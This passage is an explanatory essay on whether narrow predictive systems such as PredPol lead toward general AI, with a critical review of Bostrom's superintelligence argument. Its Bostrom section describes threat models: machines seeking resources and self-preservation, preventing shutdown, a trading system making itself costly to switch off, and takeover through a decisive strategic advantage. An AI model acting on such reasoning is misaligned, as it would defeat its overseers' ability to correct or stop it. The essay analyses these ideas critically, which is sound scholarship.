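# Whether narrow predictive AI systems are a pathway toward general machine intelligence

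## What narrow, general and predictive mean here

Predictive AI systems use records of similar cases to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, how much rain will fall tomorrow, or which word comes next in a sentence. Most of them are narrow, meaning they can do only one job. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine that could perform, or learn to perform, a wide range of cognitive tasks at about human level, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. Whether predictive systems lead toward AGI is disputed. The question matters for safety because the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine well beyond human level could escape human control.

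Two programs show why the question is hard. A burglary-prediction program uses records of past burglaries to estimate the probability of a burglary in each part of a city over the coming days. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, estimates the probability of each word that might follow a stretch of text. Engineers train both to reduce prediction error, but the burglary program can only predict burglaries, while the language model can also translate, summarise contracts, explain physics and find faults in computer code. The burglary program's narrowness suggests that reducing prediction error is not enough for general intelligence, but if it could never produce general intelligence, the language model's range would need some other explanation.

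### Predictors

The word "prediction" covers more than statements about the future. In their machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) use it for any statement about something not yet known for sure. In one of their examples, an observer guesses the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The rule with the fewest mistakes is to guess male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more, but it still fails often because the ring counts of males and females overlap.

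A predictor is a system whose output is an estimate of something unknown, usually a probability, and whose training reduces the error of that estimate. Its inputs are the facts it receives about a case, and its target is the unknown. A loss function turns each estimate into a penalty when the true answer comes in. Training changes the system's adjustable numbers, its parameters, so as to lower the average penalty over a set of past cases. In symbols, training looks for parameters ω that make

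L(ω) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; ω), yᵢ)

small, where xᵢ stands for the inputs of case i, yᵢ for its true answer, f for the prediction, ℓ for the loss and n for the number of cases.

An invented town has ten streets, each of which had a burglary in the past month. A program takes that fact as its input and estimates the probability that burglars will strike the street again this week. The target is 1 if they do and 0 if they do not, and the loss is the square of the difference between the estimate and the target. In the training week, burglars hit three of the ten streets. Because the input is the same for every street, the program must give them all the same probability. A probability of 0 gives a loss of 0 on seven streets and 1 on the other three, an average of 0.30. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 on every street. Training, in this case, is the search for the probability with the lowest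 average loss. That probability is 0.3, the share of streets that burglars hit, and its average loss is 0.21.

A low loss on past cases does not by itself show that a program will predict new cases well. Suppose the program also receives the name of each street. It could then give 1 to the three burgled streets and 0 to the rest, for a training loss of zero. If burglars choose three different streets the following week, those estimates are wrong on six streets out of ten and the average loss rises to 0.60, compared with 0.21 for the plain estimate of 0.3. Engineers therefore judge a predictor on a test set, which is a group of cases kept out of training. *Use and Misuse of Machine Learning in Anthropology* (2022) gives the usual definitions: a method generalizes well if its test loss is close to its training loss, and it overfits if the test loss is much larger. The paper also says that researchers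 should split the data before any step of training, since information from the test cases can otherwise leak in.

A language model fits this description on a far larger scale. The input is the preceding text, the target is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the output is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.61 if it was 0.01.

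Testing in this sense uses fresh data from the same process that produced the training data, so a good score shows only that a model can do what Hardt and Recht call more of the same. They add that even small natural changes in that process could badly hurt the best predictive models of 2021. If a program predicts burglaries well on last year's unseen records, that is no evidence that it can predict shoplifting, and only weak evidence that it will predict next year's burglaries if burglars change their habits.

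### Performance, breadth and action

People who call an AI system "advanced" may mean that it performs well, that it covers many tasks, or that it acts in the world without much help. These properties vary independently.

A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but can do nothing else, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Musser uses these examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) to distinguish a system's level of intelligence from its generality, and complains that recent talk of AGI conflates the two. Goertzel (2023), who helped bring the term AGI into use, expects in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that any machine able to match people in every domain will by then be vastly superhuman in some of them. "Human level" is therefore poorly described as a single point on one scale, and a record score on one task is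 not evidence of generality.

Acting on a prediction is a separate step from making it. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley drew up a table of the population of Breslau by age. It lists 598 people aged 20 and 592 aged 21, which implies that a 20-year-old had about a 1 percent chance of dying within the year. At 60 the chance was about 4 percent. Hardt and Recht recount that the English crown was then selling life annuities at fourteen times the yearly payout, a price too low for the young and too high for the old. Halley's table showed how to price an annuity by age, but somebody still had to change the price. Hardt and Recht also argue that going from predictions to successful actions is harder than it looks, because actions alter the data that one sees afterwards.

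As a working definition, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, rather than only reporting estimates. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) finds no widely accepted definition, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, gives a much narrower definition in its glossary, under which an agent makes plans, adapts over many steps with uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its environment under little or no human oversight.

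Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial system that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Both could use identical forecasts. They assign a score of zero for effect on the world to a system that only observes, but they also describe "mediated" environments, where a system has effects only through people who interpret and carry out its suggestions. A burglary map, for example, changes nothing if officers ignore it but comes close to acting if it fixes every patrol route, even though the software still outputs only numbers.

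A system that acts can still be narrow. The *Singapore Consensus*, for example, leaves self-driving cars out of its scope because it considers them narrow systems. A system can also act without much independence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, from autonomy, how far designers let the agent run without its user. Software that can send emails and move money but asks permission each time has more agency and less autonomy than software that can only rename files and never asks. For the same reason, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) holds that capability tests alone cannot measure autonomy.

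### What makes a system narrow

The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus* defines narrow intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals in a narrow domain, such as chess. The example is clear, but the definition doesn't explain what makes a domain narrow. In the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) takes the textbook definition, intelligence confined to a single task or domain, and argues that it no longer works because of language models. Calling such a model narrow because it "only does language" makes the domain so wide that the word hardly excludes anything. Calling it general because it does many things within language erases the distinction between narrow and general.

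A more practical definition is based on what happens when the task changes. Goertzel writes that even a small change in a narrow system's context or desired behaviour generally forces somebody to reprogram or reconfigure it. Kriuk turns this into a rule that a system is narrow if a human has to change it from outside whenever new circumstances call for new behaviour. The burglary program is narrow in this sense, because somebody would have to collect other records, choose other inputs and train it again to make it predict car thefts. A language model, by contrast, needs only one more sentence from its user to switch from writing a summary to writing a sonnet.

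Kriuk still counts most current models as narrow, because on his account writing a prompt is one more way for a human to do the adapting. This seems too strict. An employee who receives a new assignment also responds to outside instructions, and we wouldn't call her narrow for it. The rule works better in the graded form that Kriuk also allows, in which a system is narrower the more human intervention it needs. A sentence of instruction is much less intervention than a new training run, and we can observe which of them a new task requires.

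Observers can still disagree about whether the same models are general, because they differ on how unfamiliar a task has to be. In 2023 Goertzel classed the language models of the day as narrow, or "closed-scope", because their scope, though wider than any single person's, was limited to the kinds of task already exemplified on the internet. Goertzel wanted success in contexts qualitatively unlike anything in the training material. In the same year, Musser reports, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, but the disagreement does not depend on which version is being judged.

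Some official documents avoid the dispute by using a weaker term. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns against confusing this with AGI and classifies several systems that existed at the time as general-purpose.

For comparing systems, a narrow system can be defined as one that performs well on one task or in one domain and needs people to rebuild or retrain it for others. A system can avoid some of that rebuilding through transfer, which means using what it learned on one task to do better on another. Transfer goes beyond generalization in the sense of a good test score, because the new task need not resemble the old data. *General AI Challenge* (2017), which describes a competition for learning systems, uses the speed of learning on new tasks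 as a sign of transfer. If a program needed a million practice games to master chess from nothing, but only 200,000 after mastering shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), transfer from shogi would have reduced the chess practice it needed by 800,000 games.

A system can perform several tasks without being able to transfer skill between them. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) calls the Go program AlphaGo narrow because it could not carry its skill to similar games. AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go, but the paper also calls it narrow because its skill came from more than five million games against itself, not from generalization.

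### Three senses of "pathway"

A narrow system could be a pathway to general intelligence by extension, by method or by component. In a pathway by extension, people enlarge the system until it is general, as when a developer trains a language model on more text and finds that it handles more tasks. In a pathway by method, researchers reuse the system's technique in other systems. For example, Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957 learned to sort images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes by correcting itself after each mistake. Hardt and Recht identify this as an early case of the procedure that still trains most modern systems. In a pathway by component, the narrow system becomes part of the general one, as when a language model uses a calculator for multiplication.

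Extension is the most demanding of these claims, because the narrow system must itself become general. Kriuk grants that larger models cover far more tasks, but he argues that the result is only broader narrow intelligence, since people still do most of the adapting. The claims about method and component are easy to satisfy, so they mean little unless we know how much the narrow system contributed. A program that predicts burglaries may share its training procedure with a language model without having helped to develop that procedure. Similarly, a calculator may be part of a very capable system, but this doesn't make it an early form of AGI.

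Goertzel suggests measuring a component's contribution by asking whether the language model in a larger system supplies most of the system's intelligence and coordinates its other parts. In 2023 he thought that gradually improving language models was not a practical route to human-level AGI, but that they might well become a significant part of an AGI system.

Two questions apply to policing software, weather models, game players, language models and machines that only predict. The first is in which of these senses, if any, the system is a pathway to general intelligence. The second is whether it shows any of the dangers that Bostrom described. A system can do harm without leading toward general intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report* is about general-purpose AI, but it uses evidence from narrow systems because their risks can matter too.

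## Bostrom's account of the paths to superintelligence and its dangers

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". In a lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) explained that such a definition has to mention many domains because computers have long beaten people in single ones. A weather model that beat every human forecaster would therefore not count as a superintelligence, but it might still help to bring one about, depending partly on how a superintelligence might arise.

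### Five paths

Bostrom considers five paths: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organizations.

One path to superintelligence is artificial intelligence, in which people write or train software until it reaches and then exceeds human-level intelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide that Katja Grace wrote in 2014 for an online reading group, reports that Bostrom expected learning, handling uncertainty and forming concepts to be central to such software. He thought that rerunning evolution inside a computer would probably be impractical for about a century, though someone might find a more efficient version. He also described a "seed AI", a modest program that repeatedly improves its own design, using each improved version to make the next. He found the artificial intelligence path harder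 to foresee than brain emulation or biological enhancement, and warned that a modest system might become superhuman with little notice. The large technology companies are now pursuing artificial intelligence.

Whole brain emulation copies a mind instead of designing one. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) describes how technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and image the slices with microscopes. Software would then trace the connections between neurons, and a powerful computer would run the resulting model. He thought this required very sophisticated technology but no new theoretical breakthrough. According to Grace's guide, his very rough estimate was that the technology would arrive around the middle of the century. He expected cruder, distorted emulations to come first. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram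 of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and nobody has emulated one.

Improving biological cognition means making people cleverer. Better nutrition brings modest gains, but genetic methods could bring much larger ones. According to *SRG 4*, Grace's guide to the rest of the chapter, Bostrom thought these methods might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. One such method, iterated embryo selection, would fit many rounds of selection into a single human generation, but nobody has yet used it to produce a child. Progress would still be slow because children take years to grow up. Bostrom thought this path might reach a weak form of superintelligence by itself, and that cleverer scientists would also build intelligent machines sooner.

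A brain–computer interface connects a brain directly to a machine, for example to give a person perfect recall. Bostrom thought this path unlikely to produce superintelligence. Implants carry serious health risks, it is hard to deliver information faster than our senses already do, and the brain would probably remain the bottleneck. People also could not simply download each other's knowledge, because each brain represents concepts differently. Today's implants mainly help patients recover abilities such as speech and movement.

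Finally, a large group of people could become collectively superintelligent through better communication and incentives, less bureaucracy, and better ways of pooling information. Bostrom saw gradual progress on this path and named the internet as a candidate, but he noted that people already put vast effort into improving organizations, while the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. Many organizations now use language models daily, so this path has begun to merge with artificial intelligence.

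Bostrom argued that having several paths to superintelligence makes it more likely that somebody will eventually reach it. A participant in Grace's reading group replied that there aren't really many paths and that they are not independent. This seems at least partly right. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* shows biological enhancement and better organizations feeding back into work on AI and brain emulation, which means that much of their importance depends on those two machine paths being feasible.

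A narrow predictor could contribute to the AI path, or it could make an organization better informed. For example, a hospital that can forecast admissions makes better plans, but the forecasting program remains as narrow as before.

### What Bostrom wrote about narrow systems

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) surveyed the AI of his day and classed essentially every system in use as narrow. His main example was chess, where a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor proved enough to play like a grandmaster. He writes of such a program, "It plays chess; it can do no other." People had once supposed that a machine would need a high degree of general intelligence to play at that level, because it would have to learn abstract concepts, make flexible plans and perhaps model its opponent's thinking.

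He also explains why so many early successes in AI failed to extend to harder problems. Some programs worked by trying every possibility. In a logical system with five axioms and one rule of inference, a program can look for a five-line proof by checking 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. For a fifty-line proof the number is 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, far more than any computer can check. Enlarging such a program cannot lead to general intelligence, because the number of combinations soon becomes too large for the bigger version as well. Harder problems need a different method that exploits their structure.

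Bostrom did see narrow systems as useful steps in other ways. He wrote that many of them contain components, such as classifiers, search algorithms and planners, that might play a role in a future general intelligence or help people develop one. A classifier is a predictor whose target is a category, such as "spam" or "not spam", so he was allowing that narrow predictors could lead toward general intelligence by supplying components. He also argued that once researchers see learning problems in different fields as cases of one general problem of inference, a better algorithm can help in all of them. For example, advances in Monte Carlo methods, which approximate difficult calculations by random sampling, were directly useful in computer vision, robotics and computational genetics.

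Bostrom reported a common view that understanding language as well as a human adult is "AI-complete", or about as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence. Anyone who managed it would probably have such a machine already, or be a very short step away. This makes language a more promising starting point than chess. But the view leaves open whether a next-word predictor understands language that well. The history of chess is also a reason for caution, since experts once thought that a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect.

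Bostrom's most detailed example of harm from narrow systems is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m. a large mutual fund group started a program to sell stock-index futures, contracts tied to the level of the S&P 500. The program set its selling rate by a measure of liquidity, or how easily traders can sell without moving the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, mostly to one another. This raised trading volume, which the selling program treated as higher liquidity, so it sold even faster and prices kept falling. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. At the lowest point the market had lost a trillion dollars in value, and some shares had traded at one cent or at 100,000 dollars.

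Bostrom called this episode a digression, because the programs were not particularly intelligent and the threat was fundamentally different from that of superintelligence. He still drew lessons from it. Simple programs can interact in ways that nobody expects, and safeguards may have to work automatically because people react too slowly. The crash also showed that a program will keep following a sensible-looking instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, in this case the assumption that high trading volume meant high liquidity.

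### The growth model

The flash crash took minutes, and Bostrom thought that a machine's rise from human level to superintelligence might also be fast. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build an even better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom expressed the speed of such a process as a ratio:

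rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's equation, dI/dt = O/R, I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power, the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom gave no units for these quantities, so the equation cannot predict a date, but it can show how the shape of growth depends on its assumptions.

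*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) adapts a linear model of Bostrom's and writes the effort as O = αI + β, where β is the effort of outside researchers and αI is the effort the system puts into improving itself. Suppose α and β are both 1, recalcitrance stays at 10, and the system starts with an intelligence of 1. The units are invented, and time is in months.

At the start, the researchers and the system each contribute 1 unit of effort, so intelligence rises at a rate of 2/10, or 0.2 a month. When intelligence reaches 3, the total effort is 4 and the rate is 0.4. When it reaches 7, the effort is 8 and the rate is 0.8. Going from 1 to 3 takes about 6.9 months, and so does going from 3 to 7, even though the second gain is twice as large. The growth is exponential, with the exact solution I = 2e^(t/10) − 1.

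The table compares this case with one where the system contributes nothing to its own improvement and another where it contributes but recalcitrance rises with intelligence, according to R = 5(I + 1).

| Month | Outside effort only, constant recalcitrance | Outside effort and self-improvement, constant recalcitrance | Outside effort and self-improvement, rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
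| 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 20 | 3 | 13.8 | 5 |
| 30 | 4 | 39.2 | 7 |
| 40 | 5 | 108.2 | 9 |

Self-improvement therefore isn't enough for an explosion. If each gain in intelligence makes the next one harder to the same degree, growth is linear. *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's guide to the chapter on growth, lists several places where Bostrom expects diminishing returns, including nutrition, drugs and eventually brain emulation. Benthall therefore overstates the case in saying that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance. For AI, however, Bostrom thought that recalcitrance might well fall around human level. Researchers might find one last missing insight, a project could buy much more hardware, and a machine that reads quickly could absorb the whole internet.

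Bostrom distinguished a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, from a moderate one lasting months or years and a fast one lasting minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, and he gave a quick transition a higher probability than did the experts in a survey he cited. They put the chance of superintelligence at 10 percent within two years of human-level AI and 75 percent within thirty years.

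Grace was not persuaded, and she thinks the weakest step is the claim that a human-level system would soon reach "crossover", the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. If Google's employees spend about 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 percent of their working time, and the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. Most narrow predictors have even less effect on their own development. A burglary forecast, for example, does not help engineers write the next burglary-prediction program.

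Another objection, from the discussion under Grace's guide, has become stronger since 2014. A participant asked why a human-level machine would still have the internet left to read, since it would probably have read most of it while becoming intelligent. Language models developed in roughly this order, as developers trained them on vast amounts of web text while the models were still well below human level. The same text therefore cannot provide a large, sudden gain later.

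### The argument for danger

Fast growth would not by itself be dangerous, so Bostrom's argument needs further premises. He does not put them in a single list, but Benthall and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, both reconstruct the argument. Its main premises are these:

1. **Intelligence explosion.** Once a machine reaches about human level, its intelligence is likely to rise rapidly far beyond ours.
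2. **Decisive strategic advantage.** A system that undergoes such an explosion is likely to gain enough of a technological lead to dominate the world, so that nobody could stop it from doing as it pleased.
3. **Orthogonality.** Intelligence and final goals are independent, so a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible.
4. **Instrumental convergence.** Agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation.
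5. **Difficulty of specifying goals.** People are unlikely to succeed in giving a machine goals that match human values.

If all five hold, the likely result is a machine that nobody can stop and that uses the world's resources for purposes we would reject.

Bostrom's distinction between a learning rule and a decision rule helps show which of these premises could apply to a predictor. A learning rule turns observations into probabilities. An agent also needs a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and a decision rule, which selects the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a program estimates a 30 percent chance of rain on a field. If watering the field costs $2 and a dry field costs $10, the expected cost of not watering is 0.7 × $10 = $7. A controller that chooses the cheaper option will open the valve. Adding this controller makes the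 system an agent without changing the forecast.

| Premise | Does it need generality? | Does it need agency? | Could a pure predictor satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Only skill at improving AI | No, if people make the changes | In part, by helping its developers |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Yes, in most versions | Somebody must use the advantage | Only by giving its owners the advantage |
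| Orthogonality | No | Yes | No, because it has no final goal |
| Instrumental convergence | Yes, to find and pursue such varied means | Yes | No |
| Difficulty of specifying goals | No, though breadth makes errors more serious | Yes, in Bostrom's version | Only in a weaker form, if people choose the wrong target |

Benthall points out that an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities involved in raising intelligence, so a machine that did nothing except AI research could start one. The machine might not need to be an agent. If a predictor could estimate which new design would perform best, engineers could build that design and use it to make the next estimate. This process would be slower because each round would have to wait for people, and Benthall separately argues that prediction is hard to improve by self-modification alone.

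World domination requires a much wider range of abilities. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A participant in Grace's reading group suggested that skill in one critical field might be enough. For example, a trading system could arrange its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful firms. But the same participant added that the system would need to outwit the people trying to stop it, which takes more than skill at trading.

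Orthogonality and instrumental convergence both concern an agent's goals. A machine whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, could have reason to turn the Earth into computing hardware to help with the proof, and to prevent anyone from switching it off. Bostrom's other convergent means are keeping one's goals intact, improving one's own thinking and perfecting technology. A system that only reports rainfall probabilities does not choose means to any end. Whether a far more capable question-answering machine, which Bostrom calls an oracle, would stay that harmless is a separate question.

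Ordinary software has a milder form of the problem of specifying goals. The selling program in the flash crash used a poor measure of liquidity, and engineers training a predictor can choose a target that differs from what they care about. In a narrow system, such a mistake may lead to bad advice or a market crash. Bostrom's catastrophe requires the same kind of mistake in a system that can also plan, resist correction and overpower everyone else.

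A narrow predictor is therefore a long way from meeting all five premises. It lacks both agency and generality, and agency is much easier to add. Adding one comparison of costs made the irrigation program an agent, but no addition that small would let it write software or negotiate a contract.

### Objections to the idea of intelligence

Critics complain that Bostrom never defines "intelligence" precisely enough, though he uses the word throughout his argument. Benthall says Bostrom offers no definition that could be used to measure it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book, argues more broadly that nobody really understands what the word means, and that this makes any prediction about strong AI very uncertain.

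*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* goes further and accuses Bostrom of changing the meaning of "intelligence" from one premise to another. When he says that a superintelligence would be good at designing AI, hacking and persuasion, the word covers nearly all human cognitive abilities. In the growth model it means a single quantity, like an IQ score, because only a quantity can have a rate of change. In the case for orthogonality it means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The essay argues that a machine with the full range of human abilities could also reflect on moral dilemmas and question its own desires, so it would be unlikely to stay devoted to paperclips. If no single meaning makes all the premises plausible, the argument fails even though each premise sounds reasonable on its own.

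A reader of the essay replied that a machine could improve several abilities at once, so an intelligence explosion does not depend on a single scale of intelligence. The reader also suggested that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all of our reasoning ability. Some people with great social skills and a talent for moral philosophy have still had terrible goals.

The reply about goals seems good enough for Bostrom's argument, which requires only goals that conflict with ours, whether or not they involve paperclips. History has many examples of able people with such conflicting goals.

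The objection to the growth model is harder to answer. One repair is to let I stand only for skill at AI research, measured perhaps by how quickly a system can reduce the cost of training a model of a given quality. This is a single quantity, and improving it could produce the feedback the model describes. But a rapid rise in that skill would not automatically bring skill at hacking, persuasion or strategy. Bostrom would need to add that a much better AI researcher could build machines with those abilities too. This is plausible, since many human researchers are trying to build general systems, but it is a premise about generality that is not in the equation.

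Wilks instead complains that Bostrom declares AI dangerous without examining its methods in detail. For narrow predictors this is a serious gap, because an argument that covers every method cannot show which one will lead to superintelligence. In his September 2014 article, Bostrom acknowledged that nobody knew which approach would get there first, though he expected several to do so eventually.

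Of these paths, Bostrom favoured a mathematical approach that starts from first principles, because it would force programmers to understand what they were building. He was more worried about borrowing ideas from the brain or relying on brute computing power, since either could succeed with "less than full understanding of what is being built". Large language models are closer to the approaches that worried him. They are neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain, and developers train them with enormous computing power without knowing in detail how the finished networks produce their answers. But Bostrom doesn't mention next-word prediction as a route to general intelligence in either his article or his book's survey of existing AI.

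## Predictive policing systems

Predictive policing software estimates either where crimes will happen or which people will be involved in them. Place-based systems such as PredPol, which the Los Angeles police began using in 2011, divide a city into small cells and rank them by expected crime. Person-based systems score individuals. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, for example, named people with a high estimated risk of involvement in violent crime. *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (Oakland North, 2016) contrasts the list with PredPol.

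PredPol is a good first case because its model can be written in one line, so we can see exactly what it could and could not learn.

### The aftershock model

After an earthquake, further tremors are more likely nearby, and the extra risk fades with time. Burglary follows a similar pattern, since a break-in makes another one on the same block more likely for a while. PredPol's founders therefore borrowed a model from seismology. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe a version that divides a city into squares of 150 by 150 metres and calculates a crime rate for each:

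λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in cell n at time t, and μₙ is the cell's background rate, which depends on its record over the past year. The sum runs over the earlier crimes in the cell, with tᵢ the time of crime i. Each crime immediately adds θω to the rate, and this increase then shrinks at a speed set by ω. Each crime leads to an average of θ further crimes.

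Suppose a cell has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. Burglaries occurred there 2 and 10 days ago. The more recent burglary adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.2) = 0.0164 to the rate, and the older one adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−1) = 0.0074. The total is 0.0437 crimes a day, more than twice the background rate. A neighbouring cell with a background rate of 0.03 and no recent crime ranks lower today. If ten days pass without a burglary in either cell, the first cell's rate falls to 0.0287 and it ranks below its neighbour.

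During training, the software estimates the background rates, θ, and ω from past records, which don't identify which crimes were aftershocks. It starts with guesses and uses them to calculate the probability that each crime was an aftershock of each earlier one. It then re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. If a burglary happened in the example cell today, the probability that it belonged to the background would be 0.02/0.0437, or 46 percent. The other 54 percent would be the probability that it was an aftershock of one of the two earlier burglaries, with most of that assigned to the more recent one.

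Police then receive a map of the twenty highest-ranked cells for each shift. Even these cells usually have no crime during the shift. The example cell, with its raised rate, has only about a 2 percent chance of a burglary in the next twelve hours.

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated crime programmes, lists only four inputs to the model: the date, time, location and type of each recorded crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that such a model can only predict where police will record incidents, which may differ from where crimes happen.

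### Trials in the field

Mohler and colleagues tested the model in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. The trials partly overlapped and totaled 510 test days. Each day, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately predicted which map cells would have burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. Patrol officers then received one of the two maps at random, without knowing that there were two kinds.

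The researchers measured each map's accuracy on days when officers did not receive it, so that patrols could not affect the result. In Southwest Division, the algorithm's cells contained 46 of 986 crimes, or 4.7 percent. The analyst's cells contained 20 of 933, or 2.1 percent, and random cells would have contained about 1 percent. In two districts of Kent, England, the algorithm's cells contained 9.8 and 6.8 percent of crimes, compared with 6.8 and 4.0 percent for a human analyst's. The algorithm's predictions therefore contained real information about where crimes would happen, although more than 95 percent of the crimes in Southwest Division happened outside its cells.

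Its effect on crime is less certain. The paper's best-known result, a 7.4 percent reduction, comes from comparing each day's crime with the minutes officers spent in the marked cells. On days with the algorithm's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this meant 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would have had 58 without the patrols. The 7.4 percent reduction is relative to no patrol at all, although CrimeSolutions, which rates the programme "Promising", describes it as an improvement over patrols that followed the analysts' maps.

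On days with the analysts' maps, the estimated effect was 0.47 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes (standard error 0.51), which was not statistically significant. This was about half the estimate for the algorithm's maps, 0.98 fewer crimes (standard error 0.43). The difference of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.67, so it could easily be chance and doesn't show that the algorithm's patrols prevented more crime.

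Patrol time is also a problem, because officers went to the cells only when they had time to spare. A day with many crimes leaves them less spare time, so crime would look lower on days of heavy patrol even if the patrols had no effect. The paper discloses that two of its authors had co-founded PredPol and three others sat on the company's board of advisers.

Kent Police scrapped PredPol after a five-year pilot. In The Week's *Can you police by machine?*, a superintendent says the software had a good record of predicting where crimes were likely, but it was harder to show that the force had used the information to reduce crime. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, tested a different forecasting program in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. In 2014 it reported no statistically significant effect on property crime, though the trial covered only six police districts and would probably have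 missed a small effect.

### The Plainfield predictions

The lowest published success rate comes from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. In 2023, The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with the city's crime reports. Each prediction named a type of crime, a police shift and a box of about 500 by 500 feet. Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than half a percent, matched a later reported crime.

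This is a poor result, but it shouldn't be judged against 100 percent. The software issued 80 predictions a day in a city that averaged about one crime a day of the types it covered. The Markup counted 336 such crimes in the whole period. If each had matched one prediction, the success rate would still have been only 1.4 percent.

The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than someone blindly throwing darts at a map. A rough calculation suggests that this understates its performance, at least for robbery and aggravated assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 465 of the slightly larger boxes that The Markup used for matching. The period included about 634 shifts, giving roughly 295,000 combinations of box and shift. There were 139 robberies and aggravated assaults, so 5,722 random predictions would have matched about three times. The software's 5,722 predictions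 matched 32 times. Its advantage over chance was smaller for burglary, where about 10,100 random predictions would have matched four times and the software correctly predicted eight burglaries.

Throwing darts is a very low standard, however, because crime is concentrated in a few places. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks. Police officers already know many of these places. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. The Los Angeles comparison with human analysts is therefore more informative than the Plainfield figure, even though the company's founders took part in that comparison.

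The Markup left out 129 predictions because an officer had visited the box during the shift. If an officer arrives and no crime follows, the prediction may have been wrong, or the visit may have prevented the crime. Leaving out visited boxes avoids this ambiguity, but it can make the software look worse than it is if officers tend to visit the boxes with the highest risk. In Plainfield, officials said they never used the software to direct patrols, and including the visited boxes made no significant difference. In a city whose officers followed the map closely, too few unvisited boxes might remain for a fair test.

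### The feedback loop

When police follow the map, their patrols can affect the records used to make the next map. This is a feedback loop, in which predictions change the events or records that later predictions are based on.

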